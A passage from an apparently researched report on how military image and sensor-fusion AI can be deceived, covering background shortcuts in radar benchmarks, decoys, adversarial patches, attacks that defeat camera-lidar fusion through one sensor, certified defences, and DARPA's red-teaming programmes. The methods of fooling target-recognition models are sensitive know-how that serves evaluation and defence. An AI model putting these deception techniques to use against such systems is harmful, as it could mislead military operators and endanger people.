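Radar images of vehicles provide a military example of weak cues. MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years, and networks now identify about 99 per cent of its vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images share the same background, so the network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

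This shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network trained on whole pictures might not use it, especially as a network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5 per cent. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, is better evidence that a classifier can rely on the ground. They took a classifier trained on whole pictures and tested it on pictures with the ground removed, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Some of that fall may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on vehicles against a blank background.

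Shaya also tested a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 civilian vehicles in several kinds of scene. A network trained in two simple scenes was right on 96.8 per cent of other pictures from those scenes, but on only 22.8 per cent of pictures from three cluttered ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on only a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The wider background had been misleading the network, but hiding it recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. Background may account for more of the loss than that, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two thirds of the cropped picture was still ground.

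Optimisation is partly responsible here. Using the ground in the images helped the network score higher on MSTAR, so a developer trying to raise that score had no reason to prevent it. An enemy could benefit without knowing this, by moving launchers from a field to a factory yard. But nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the network, and Shaya did not compare it with one tuned for a different goal.

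### Confident and wrong

The best-known example of false confidence is the US Air Force targeting model from 2021, which was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of the test by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The developers first gave the model oblique views of one surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

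The cause was distribution shift, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The general blamed the training data. The article adds that the result shows how vulnerable such models are to false data, which is a reasonable worry, but this test involved no false data from an enemy.

A change of viewing angle alone can have an effect this large. Shaya trained a network on radar pictures taken from 15 degrees above the horizontal. It was right 88 per cent of the time on other pictures from that angle, but only 22.4 per cent of the time on pictures from 60 degrees. Collecting the same number of pictures from more angles did not help. Accuracy depended mainly on how close the test angle was to the nearest training angle.

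Adding pictures from the new angle for only some vehicles could make the network worse at recognising the others. When Shaya added them for most vehicles, accuracy on the few left out fell from 22.4 to 9 per cent, because the network labelled most of those few as vehicles it had seen from that angle. This matters for an army that updates its image library, because an enemy's newest launcher is the vehicle most likely to be missing from it.

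It is less clear that optimisation caused the Air Force model's false confidence, though it plausibly could have. Common training methods reward a model for putting more probability on the correct label, so a model that already gets nearly every training picture right can still improve its score by becoming more certain. To test this explanation, developers would have to train a second model on the same oblique pictures, tune it so that its confidence matched its accuracy, and test both models on pictures taken from above. If the second model were just as overconfident, optimisation would not be to blame. The article mentions no such comparison.

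Decoys can also make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose that before the war the launcher model's alarms had an average confidence of 90 per cent, and 90 per cent of them were correct. The enemy then sets out the 100 decoys, and the model scores them like real launchers. Average confidence stays at about 90 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the alarms are now correct. Calibration measured before the enemy reacted can therefore become as outdated as precision.

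### What the institution rewards

The argument against precision-optimised models depends on armed forces rewarding precision, but they may instead reward progress up a scale of technological readiness. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-level scale, which Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A programme manager who needs to reach the next level has more reason to get the software connected and working than to find out what would mislead it.

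*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), reports Steven Feldstein's claim that armed forces were running these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. Feldstein is a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. He is an outside critic, however, and we can't tell from the number of strikes what orders the software's users had.

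If he is right, "precision-optimised" misdescribes how these systems were used. An organisation that wants more targets has a reason to lower the alarm threshold, which raises recall and usually reduces precision. It may also welcome the effects of deception. In the launcher example, the decoys raised the number of alarms from about 50 to about 130. A headquarters that counted every alarm as a target would record a rise of about 160 per cent, although two in three alarms were now false.

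The headquarters would discover its mistake only by checking what it had hit. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody makes such checks. He said that without them, nobody can know whether the tools are making things better or worse. An army that doesn't check can't optimise its wartime precision, because it doesn't know what that precision is.

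In Syria, a correct detection led to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A test that counted detections would score this as a success because the vehicle was real, even though the commander could not tell from the label "vehicle" who was inside. Shabibi also found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but he could not isolate its effect because the number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified.

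Outdated intelligence was already a known factor in the Minab school strike. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had also relied too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its own findings when the IBTimes UK article appeared in late November. Pressure for more targets could explain such reliance, but so could a shortage of analysts.

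### Lower accuracy does not buy robustness

A less accurate model is not necessarily a better choice for a buyer. The table compares the launcher model (A) with two hypothetical models, B and C. B and C each find 40 of the 50 launchers and raise 19 false alarms on ordinary objects, so the pre-war test does not distinguish them.

| Model | Precision before decoys | Decoys accepted, out of 100 | Precision with decoys |
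|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 | 35% |
| B | 68% | 20 | 51% |
| C | 68% | 80 | 29% |

A buyer who ranked the models by their pre-war scores would choose A and do worse than with B. A buyer who distrusted high scores on principle might choose C, which is worse than A in every respect.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted curves, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy could withstand only about half as much change as one with 70 per cent. But the classifiers differed in design as well as accuracy, so the pattern doesn't show that making a given model less accurate would protect it.

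Other comparisons contradict that idea. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, one training method beat another on both clean accuracy (85.6 against 80.7 per cent) and accuracy under attack (46.6 against 21.3 per cent). Bunzel found that the ten most robust models on one CIFAR-10 test averaged 93.7 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 87.5 per cent for all 98 models. The better models may owe this to more data or larger networks, but that is a reason to use more data or larger networks rather than accept a worse model.

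The same concern about weak cues applies to the radar pictures. Shaya trained a much simpler network on MSTAR, and it identified only 80.6 per cent of the vehicles in whole pictures. With the vehicle blacked out it still scored 61.8 per cent, about three quarters of its full score and roughly the same proportion as the 99 per cent network. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a larger model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1 per cent on whole pictures, the same as the original network, but 79.2 per cent with the vehicle blacked out, compared with the original's 73.3. A buyer who saw only the benchmark scores would have thought SARATR-X and the original network equally good at recognising vehicles.

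## Hardening the model and cross-checking its sensors

A model's score on clean data does not show whether it will resist deception, so developers who want resistance have to work on it directly. They can harden the model or check its answers against a different kind of sensor. Each approach works against some deceptions, and a well-made decoy is the hardest case for both.

### Training on the worst case

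In ordinary training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training instead reduces the average error on the worst permitted version of each picture. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

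Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the error. The attacker adds a change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the error as large as possible. The developer picks the weights that keep this largest error small.

Training alternates between altering pictures to mislead the model and adjusting the model to handle them. The software takes a batch of pictures and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, as in the RAND team's attack on its small model. It trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats these two steps perhaps ten times. Then it adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered pictures. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training.

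Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported one of the best results so far in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). On CIFAR-10, their largest model correctly classified 93.7 per cent of clean pictures and 73.7 per cent of pictures altered by an attack, with the usual limit on how far each pixel may change. That is nine points better on clean pictures and 21 points better under attack than the most robust network that Yang and colleagues tested in 2020, though the attacks differed. The newer model still gets more than a quarter of the altered pictures wrong. The result also required a very large network and a huge number of computer-generated training pictures, on a task far easier than finding launchers in drone video.

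The result is also limited because the search for the worst change seldom finds the true worst. The developers have trained against the strongest attack they could compute, but a stronger one may exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 published defences they examined, although most of the inventors had already tested theirs against adaptive attacks.

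The training also covers only the kinds of change the developers chose. A model that has learned to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail when a patch changes a few pixels completely. Developers can train against patches instead, but they then need to search for the worst patch during training. The RAND team's radar detector recovered nearly all its lost score after retraining, but it had learned to cope with only one fixed trick.

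### What a certificate covers

A certified defence relies on a proof of robustness instead of a search for attacks. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture can't much alter the share of copies that get each label, because the original and the altered picture produce largely the same range of noisy copies.

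Suppose that at least a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, and that the noise has a standard deviation of σ. No change smaller than R can then alter the winning label, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values of the picture.

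A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers only very small changes. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of 1.73 and so falls outside the guarantee. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, the guarantee covers a shift in each value of less than half a step on the usual scale of 255. The roof decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed filled a square about 36 pixels wide. To stay inside the guarantee, it could change each colour value by an average of only about 1 per cent of the full range, which is too faint for anyone to bother printing.

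More noise gives a larger radius if p stays the same, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed model's accuracy fell from 67 to 44 per cent. They also used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, far too many for live video.

Patches need a different kind of certificate, because an attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers one part of the picture at a time with a blank mask, using positions chosen so that at least one mask must hide any patch up to a given size. If the model gives the same label every time, the software returns that label. If one masked picture gets a different label from the rest, the software adds a second mask to it at every position. If its label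 never changes, the first mask probably hid the patch, so the software returns that label.

If the model labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, then provably no patch of the stated size can change the answer, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever he knows about the defence. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of clean pictures correctly and guaranteed the correct label for 62.1 per cent against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture.

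That result is useful for a wide scene with a small patch in it, but much less so once software has cropped the picture to a single vehicle. A decal two metres square covers 40 per cent of a vehicle five metres long and two wide, and a mask large enough to hide the decal would hide at least as much of the vehicle. Some of the same researchers later extended masking to detectors, but a guarantee for a detector still depends on how much of the object remains visible.

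### Why a decoy falls outside the guarantee

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same when someone alters the picture slightly, but not that the answer is right. If a model labels a photograph of an inflatable launcher as "launcher", randomised smoothing will certify the mistake as readily as a correct label.

The formula for adversarial training has the same gap. It assumes the attacker starts with a real launcher and changes its picture within the limit, so the correct label is still "launcher". A decoy is a different object, and its correct label is different too. If its picture is very close to that of a launcher, adversarial training pushes the model towards giving both the same label, which is what the enemy wants.

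Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to images that altered the correct answer according to human judges, for instance by turning one handwritten digit into another. The changes were within the limits that adversarially trained and certified models had learned to ignore, so the models gave the original answer. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made the models worse at detecting these changes. The experiment altered digital images, so it doesn't show how much more often a hardened model would accept real decoys, but a buyer has good reason to measure decoy acceptance before and after hardening.

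Many other physical deceptions, such as a camouflage net, a blanket that hides engine heat, or a false superstructure, also change far more of the picture than certificates usually allow. Moving the launcher from a field to a factory yard may do so too. Hardening may still help against these methods, but the certified number doesn't measure how much.

Developers can retrain a model on decoys the defender has identified, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but this helps only if the sensor records some difference between the decoy and the real thing. If it records none, the defender needs another sensor.

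### Reserve models, scrambled pixels and changes of scale

Some defences are meant to make the enemy's preparations useless without changing the training method. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on the small CIFAR-10 model from their study of attacker knowledge.

One defense was to hold models in reserve. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and deploys only one. If he learns that the enemy has stolen the deployed model, he replaces it with one of the others, so the enemy's copy no longer matches the model in use.

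The drawback is that each model learns from less data. The single model trained on all the data was right 18 per cent of the time against an uninformed attacker and 8 per cent against one with a copy of the model. Three models trained on a third of the data each were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time against the uninformed attacker, which is little better than guessing. Taking 11 per cent as typical, and assuming that the defender notices every theft and replaces the stolen model at once, keeping models in reserve does better only if the chance of theft is above 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the calculation, and recommend the method only when such a theft is very likely.

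The other defence was to scramble the picture's pixels in a secret way before the model processed them, in training as well as in use. An attack that depends on the exact arrangement of pixels then mostly fails. But image models of this type recognise objects by combining neighbouring pixels into edges and shapes. Scrambling destroys these, and it lowered the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. If that means percentage points, as most of the study's figures do, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 73 to 53 per cent.

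Zhang and colleagues say that scrambling made the attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but they give no score for the scrambled model under attack. The protection must depend on keeping the arrangement secret, since an attacker who has it can run his own pictures through the same process. The defender also loses the 20 per cent even when nobody attacks. If anything, scrambling helps decoys, because it removes fine detail that the model could use to tell them from launchers.

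Their third idea needs fewer resources but is untested. Printed patches work only within a limited range of sizes, so the defender could enlarge and shrink each image, run a separate model at each scale and combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues expect no patch would fool the models at every scale, and that at worst the models would disagree and a person would look at the image. An army that lacks the resources for several models could train a single one to recognise targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the enemy to make very large patches.

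The desert trial gives this some support, since shrinking one patch by about a tenth removed its effect. But an attacker who knows about the defence can calculate a single pattern for a range of scales. That pattern will probably be weaker at each scale, and a test would have to measure by how much.

The rule for combining the models' answers also matters. Suppose five models each raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of 950 ordinary objects, and the system reports a launcher whenever any one model does. If their errors are independent, the false alarms rise from about five to about 24. Even if the system now finds all 50 launchers in the area, its precision falls from 90 to 68 per cent. A good decoy looks like a launcher at every scale, so it also has five chances to set off an alarm instead of one.

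Zhang and colleagues propose a similar defence for intercepted speech, where slightly lowering the sampling rate had done so much damage. The defender could convert every recording to the lowest rate in use and train one model at that rate, or train on many different rates. They also found that a simple statistical plot separated the originals from recordings with added static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate. Software might therefore flag those recordings as altered, but recordings with calculated noise were much harder to tell from the originals.

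### What a second and third sensor add

A calculated pattern is hard to detect from the picture alone. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott and Stump (2019) therefore argued that robustness would come from treating a learned model as one part of a larger system, in which other models and other kinds of data can verify its answers. For example, a camera and a radar can check each other because a pattern printed in coloured ink doesn't affect the radar and a false radio signal doesn't affect the camera.

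The benefit of cross-checking depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time. Suppose an optical model, a radar model and a signals model each misjudge 10 per cent of objects, independently of one another, and the system takes the majority vote. The majority is wrong when at least two models are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. All three are wrong on one object in 1,000.

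Now suppose that 5 per cent of objects are hard for every sensor, so all three models fail on them, and that the models still fail independently on the rest. Each model's overall error rate remains 10 per cent, so testing each model separately would show no difference. But the majority is now wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and all three are wrong on about 50 objects in 1,000.

Shared training data can produce such objects. If developers have never seen a new type of launcher, all three models will lack examples of it. Developers may also label radar images from optical images of the same place. An analyst who mistook a decoy for a launcher in the optical image would then put the same error into both models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also worry more generally that the same unusual cases may be difficult for models built on similar neural networks.

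An enemy can also create the hard objects himself. The next table again uses the area with 50 launchers and 100 decoys, but leaves out other false alarms. The camera recognises 90 per cent of launchers, the radar 80 per cent and the signals receiver 50 per cent, because crews often keep radio silence. A simple inflatable decoy fools the camera 80 per cent of the time and the radar 10 per cent, but never the receiver, because it transmits nothing. A multi-spectral decoy, with metal reflectors and a transmitter, fools the camera 80 per cent of the time, the radar 70 per cent and the receiver 60 per cent. All these rates are invented, and the sensors' errors are independent of one another for each type of object.

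| Rule for reporting a launcher | Launchers found | Simple decoys accepted | Precision | Multi-spectral decoys accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 80% | 36% | 80% | 36% |
| Any one sensor | 99% | 82% | 38% | 98% | 34% |
| Two of three | 85% | 8% | 84% | 79% | 35% |
| All three | 36% | 0% | 100% | 34% | 35% |

The two-of-three rule works very well against simple decoys, rejecting more than nine in ten while missing a few launchers. No rule does better than the camera alone against multi-spectral decoys, and the strictest rule also misses nearly two thirds of the launchers.

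The rule also determines how many sensors the enemy has to defeat. If all the sensors must agree, he can hide a launcher by defeating one of them, for example by switching off the launcher's radio. If any one sensor is enough, he can plant a false launcher by fooling one. A majority vote makes both deceptions harder, which is a reason to prefer it when the defender doesn't know which to expect.

Fusion can still be worthwhile when it can't detect the best decoys, because those decoys cost more. If the enemy can afford only 30 multi-spectral decoys in place of 100 simple ones, precision under the two-of-three rule is 64 per cent instead of 35. Singer and Graham found firms advertising radar, infrared and visual camouflage in one product, which suggests that this extra cost may fall, so the defender should check the price of such equipment.

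### The Uber crash and the loss of tracking history

A system with several sensors can also fail because its software combines their data badly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues used the federal accident report to work out how the car's software handled the sensor data.

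The software classified each object, then used its past positions to predict where it would go. During the last 5.6 seconds, it changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too few past positions to predict that she would cross the car's path.

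Nobody was trying to deceive the car, and at least one sensor had been detecting her for several seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. According to the accident report, the updated version would have prevented the collision.

Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson about majority voting from the crash, since two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly and would have outvoted the third. The crash supports that lesson only indirectly because, by their own reading, the car did not take a vote or fuse its data, but relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently. The crash provides better evidence about the discarded history, because the repair addressed that problem.

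If a surveillance system had the same fault, an enemy could exploit it more easily than he could hide a launcher. He would only need to make the launcher's label flicker between "launcher", "lorry" and "unknown" as it drives, and the software would keep losing its route. The desert patches failed to hide a Jeep, but they sometimes made the detector draw two boxes on it, so they might be good enough to cause this flicker. Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a running record of each object and match new detections to it by position, whatever their label. Trackers that consider several explanations of the data at once already work similarly.

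### Beating fused systems through one sensor

Zhang and colleagues expected that using several types of sensor would defeat adversarial patterns, because each known attack worked on only one type. Research on self-driving cars has since weakened that argument, and one counterexample was already in print when they wrote.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered the shape of ordinary roadside objects such as traffic cones. Cameras and lidar both respond to shape, so both could miss the same altered object. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across several objects and fusion systems. In simulations with a commercial-grade driving system, the car hit the object every time. The team also 3D-printed such objects and recorded them with real sensors.

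*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) went further by attacking only the camera. Patches calculated for six models that combine camera and lidar data reduced the accuracy of all six, even though the lidar data remained correct. In the strongest reported case, mean average precision fell from 82 to 35 per cent.

This can happen because many modern systems merge the raw features from both sensors inside a single network, which produces one answer, instead of having separate models vote. Merging usually improves accuracy on clean data, since the network can combine faint clues from both sensors. But ordinary training doesn't stop the network from relying mainly on the camera, and a patch that corrupts the camera's data can then outweigh the correct lidar data. A vote between separate models loses some of those faint clues but limits how much any one sensor can affect the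 result.

Developers can adapt adversarial training to make a fusion model less vulnerable to a single corrupted sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, corrupted one sensor at a time and trained the network on whichever corruption reduced its performance most. They used random noise and similar faults, so an attack calculated to defeat the network may still do more damage.

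These experiments concern cars, at distances of tens of metres. A camera and a lidar are also more alike than a camera and a radio receiver, so an attacker would find it harder to design one object that fools a camera, an imaging radar and a signals model together. For a surveillance system, the useful test is to corrupt one sensor at a time while the others stay correct. Fusion has become a weakness if the combined system then does worse than the uncorrupted sensors would on their own.

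### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which was meant to produce general defences and a theory of when they work. Much of what GARD released publicly was testing resources. In December 2021 DARPA announced the release of Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks on models, along with an IBM-maintained toolbox of attacks and defences, training material from Google, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in everyday scenes.

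These tools make it easier for a buyer to repeat a supplier's test or run a stronger one, but they don't provide the guarantee in the programme's name. The toolbox includes many defences, but a developer still has to test whether any of them works for a particular model against an adaptive enemy.

The successor programme is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have tested attacks mostly under tightly controlled conditions, and the operational risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack working military robots in realistic surroundings. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages it, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too heavily on the model and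 neglected the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it.

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine attacking a drone, followed by two months of writing up. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract database BidPulsar lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin that month, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. If the schedule began with the February awards, the ground-vehicle exercise should end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027.

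Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, gave the formula by which DARPA will judge the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour averages 12 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 2. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise is an R 40 per cent above the starting value, which would be 2.8 in this example.

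The red team could reach that goal by cutting the time and cost of the same attack by about 70 per cent, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would matter, because an enemy will use cheap attacks often. But a reader who sees only a rise in R can't tell whether the vehicles were more fragile or the attackers more efficient, and so needs to see P separately.

In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that the programme aims to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense", although some press coverage describes these contracts as work on defending AI. The red team will, however, tell the vehicles' developers what it finds. The test design is still stronger than in most of the published studies. The red team must consider several sensors at once, will work with different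 amounts of knowledge about the target, and will try to poison training data as well as deceive the finished system.

SABER will provide only part of the information a surveillance buyer needs. A robot's average speed over rough ground is a poor guide to how many decoys a target-recognition model would mistake for real targets, though the drone's reconnaissance missions may be a better one. The program doesn't cover language models. Its results also may not become public, because people need a secret-level clearance to take part in the exercises and DARPA must approve anything the contractors want to publish.

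## Letting the system report doubt

Hardening a model and cross-checking its sensors are both meant to produce a correct answer, but a decoy that looks right to every sensor can defeat both. Designers can instead make the system show its user how uncertain the answer is. It might display an accurate confidence figure, refuse to answer, list several candidate labels, or keep several complete explanations of the data until better evidence arrives. The later options in this list keep more possibilities open but leave the user with more to do.

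### Calibrated confidence

A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence figures suggest, so about 80 of every 100 labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many image classifiers were badly overconfident. When one network sorted pictures into 100 categories, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

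They corrected most of this with temperature scaling. A network gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one number, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled pictures held back from training. If "launcher" scores 4 and "lorry" scores 2, the usual conversion gives "launcher" 88 per cent. Dividing both scores by 2 before converting them lowers that to 73 per cent. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. For the network above, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 1.3 points.

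Developers choose the number used in temperature scaling to fit one set of pictures, and it may fit poorly when the pictures change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) distorted test pictures and found that calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling on clean pictures did not prevent this, though averaging several separately trained networks helped. Decoys can do more damage than these distortions, which nobody had chosen to deceive the models. In the hypothetical launcher example, the model's alarms kept an average confidence of 90 per cent when only 35 per cent were correct.

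A model can also be well calibrated and still be useless. If 5 per cent of the objects in an area are launchers, a model that gives every object a 5 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find them. A buyer needs to know how well the model's probabilities separate launchers from other objects, as well as how well calibrated they are.

### Refusing to answer

A system with a calibrated confidence figure can refer the hardest cases to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when it should do so. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below one in 20, that is, when its confidence is above 95 per cent. This rule minimises expected loss as long as the confidence figure is accurate.

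The system's confidence may be wrong under attack, so researchers have tried to build detectors that recognise a manipulated picture and refuse to label it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that this task is closely linked to labelling the picture correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original showed.

Suppose a detector labels every unaltered picture correctly and, when a picture has been altered by at most ε, either labels it correctly or refuses to label it. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without ever refusing. The classifier runs the detector on the altered picture and returns the label if there is one. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture that the detector accepts. At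 least one exists, because the original lies within that distance. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

The search would take far too long to be practical, so the proof is mainly useful for checking claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly kept 75 per cent accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at size 1.45. The best classifier then known reached 30 per cent at that size. Another detector supposedly resisted changes large enough to turn a typical handwritten digit into a different one.

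Weak testing explains most of these claims, since most of the inventors had not tried adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) did so in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and got past all ten detectors they examined. Detectors with mathematical certificates perform about as the proof predicts. One guaranteed 37 per cent accuracy, while a leading certified classifier guaranteed 39 per cent against changes half as large. On that evidence, letting a model refuse to answer roughly doubles the size of the change it can withstand, a real but limited gain.

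The proof does not apply to patches, because the number of pixels a patch covers is not a distance in the mathematical sense the proof requires. Neither the proof nor certificates apply to decoys. A model tends to withhold a label when an object resembles two things equally or resembles nothing it has learned. Many half-hidden launchers and crude decoys fit that description, but a good decoy will usually get a confident label.

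### A list of candidate labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model, but a poor model produces large sets. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the usual procedure, which requires labelled cases that developers did not use in training. The procedure has three steps, shown here for 99 such calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent.

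1. Run the model on each of the 99 cases and score how badly it did on the true label. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, the position is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of cases.
3. For a new object, score every possible label in the same way and keep each label whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

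Suppose the cut-off is 0.72, and the model gives a new object a probability of 0.6 for "launcher", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0.1 for "decoy". The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the first two are below the cut-off, so the operator sees "launcher or lorry".

The guarantee holds if the new object resembles the 99 old ones, because the score of its true label is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time.

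This is an average over all objects, so it can hide a failure on the ones that matter. If 5 per cent of objects are launchers, the sets could omit "launcher" for every one of them and still reach 90 per cent by including the correct label for 95 per cent of the rest. Developers can calibrate separately for launchers, but they then need at least nine labelled launchers for a 90 per cent target and 99 for a 99 per cent target.

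The guarantee also depends on the new object resembling the old ones. The old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. An enemy who uses deception breaks this assumption deliberately. Suppose the enemy adds 100 decoys to an area with 1,000 objects, and the model gives "launcher" a probability of 0.95 for 80 of them. With the cut-off above, each of those 80 sets contains only "launcher", so the operator sees no sign of doubt. If the sets for the other 20 include "decoy", overall coverage falls only from 90 to about 84 per cent. Someone who monitored overall coverage might not notice that the method was failing on four decoys in five.

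### Sets that survive an attack

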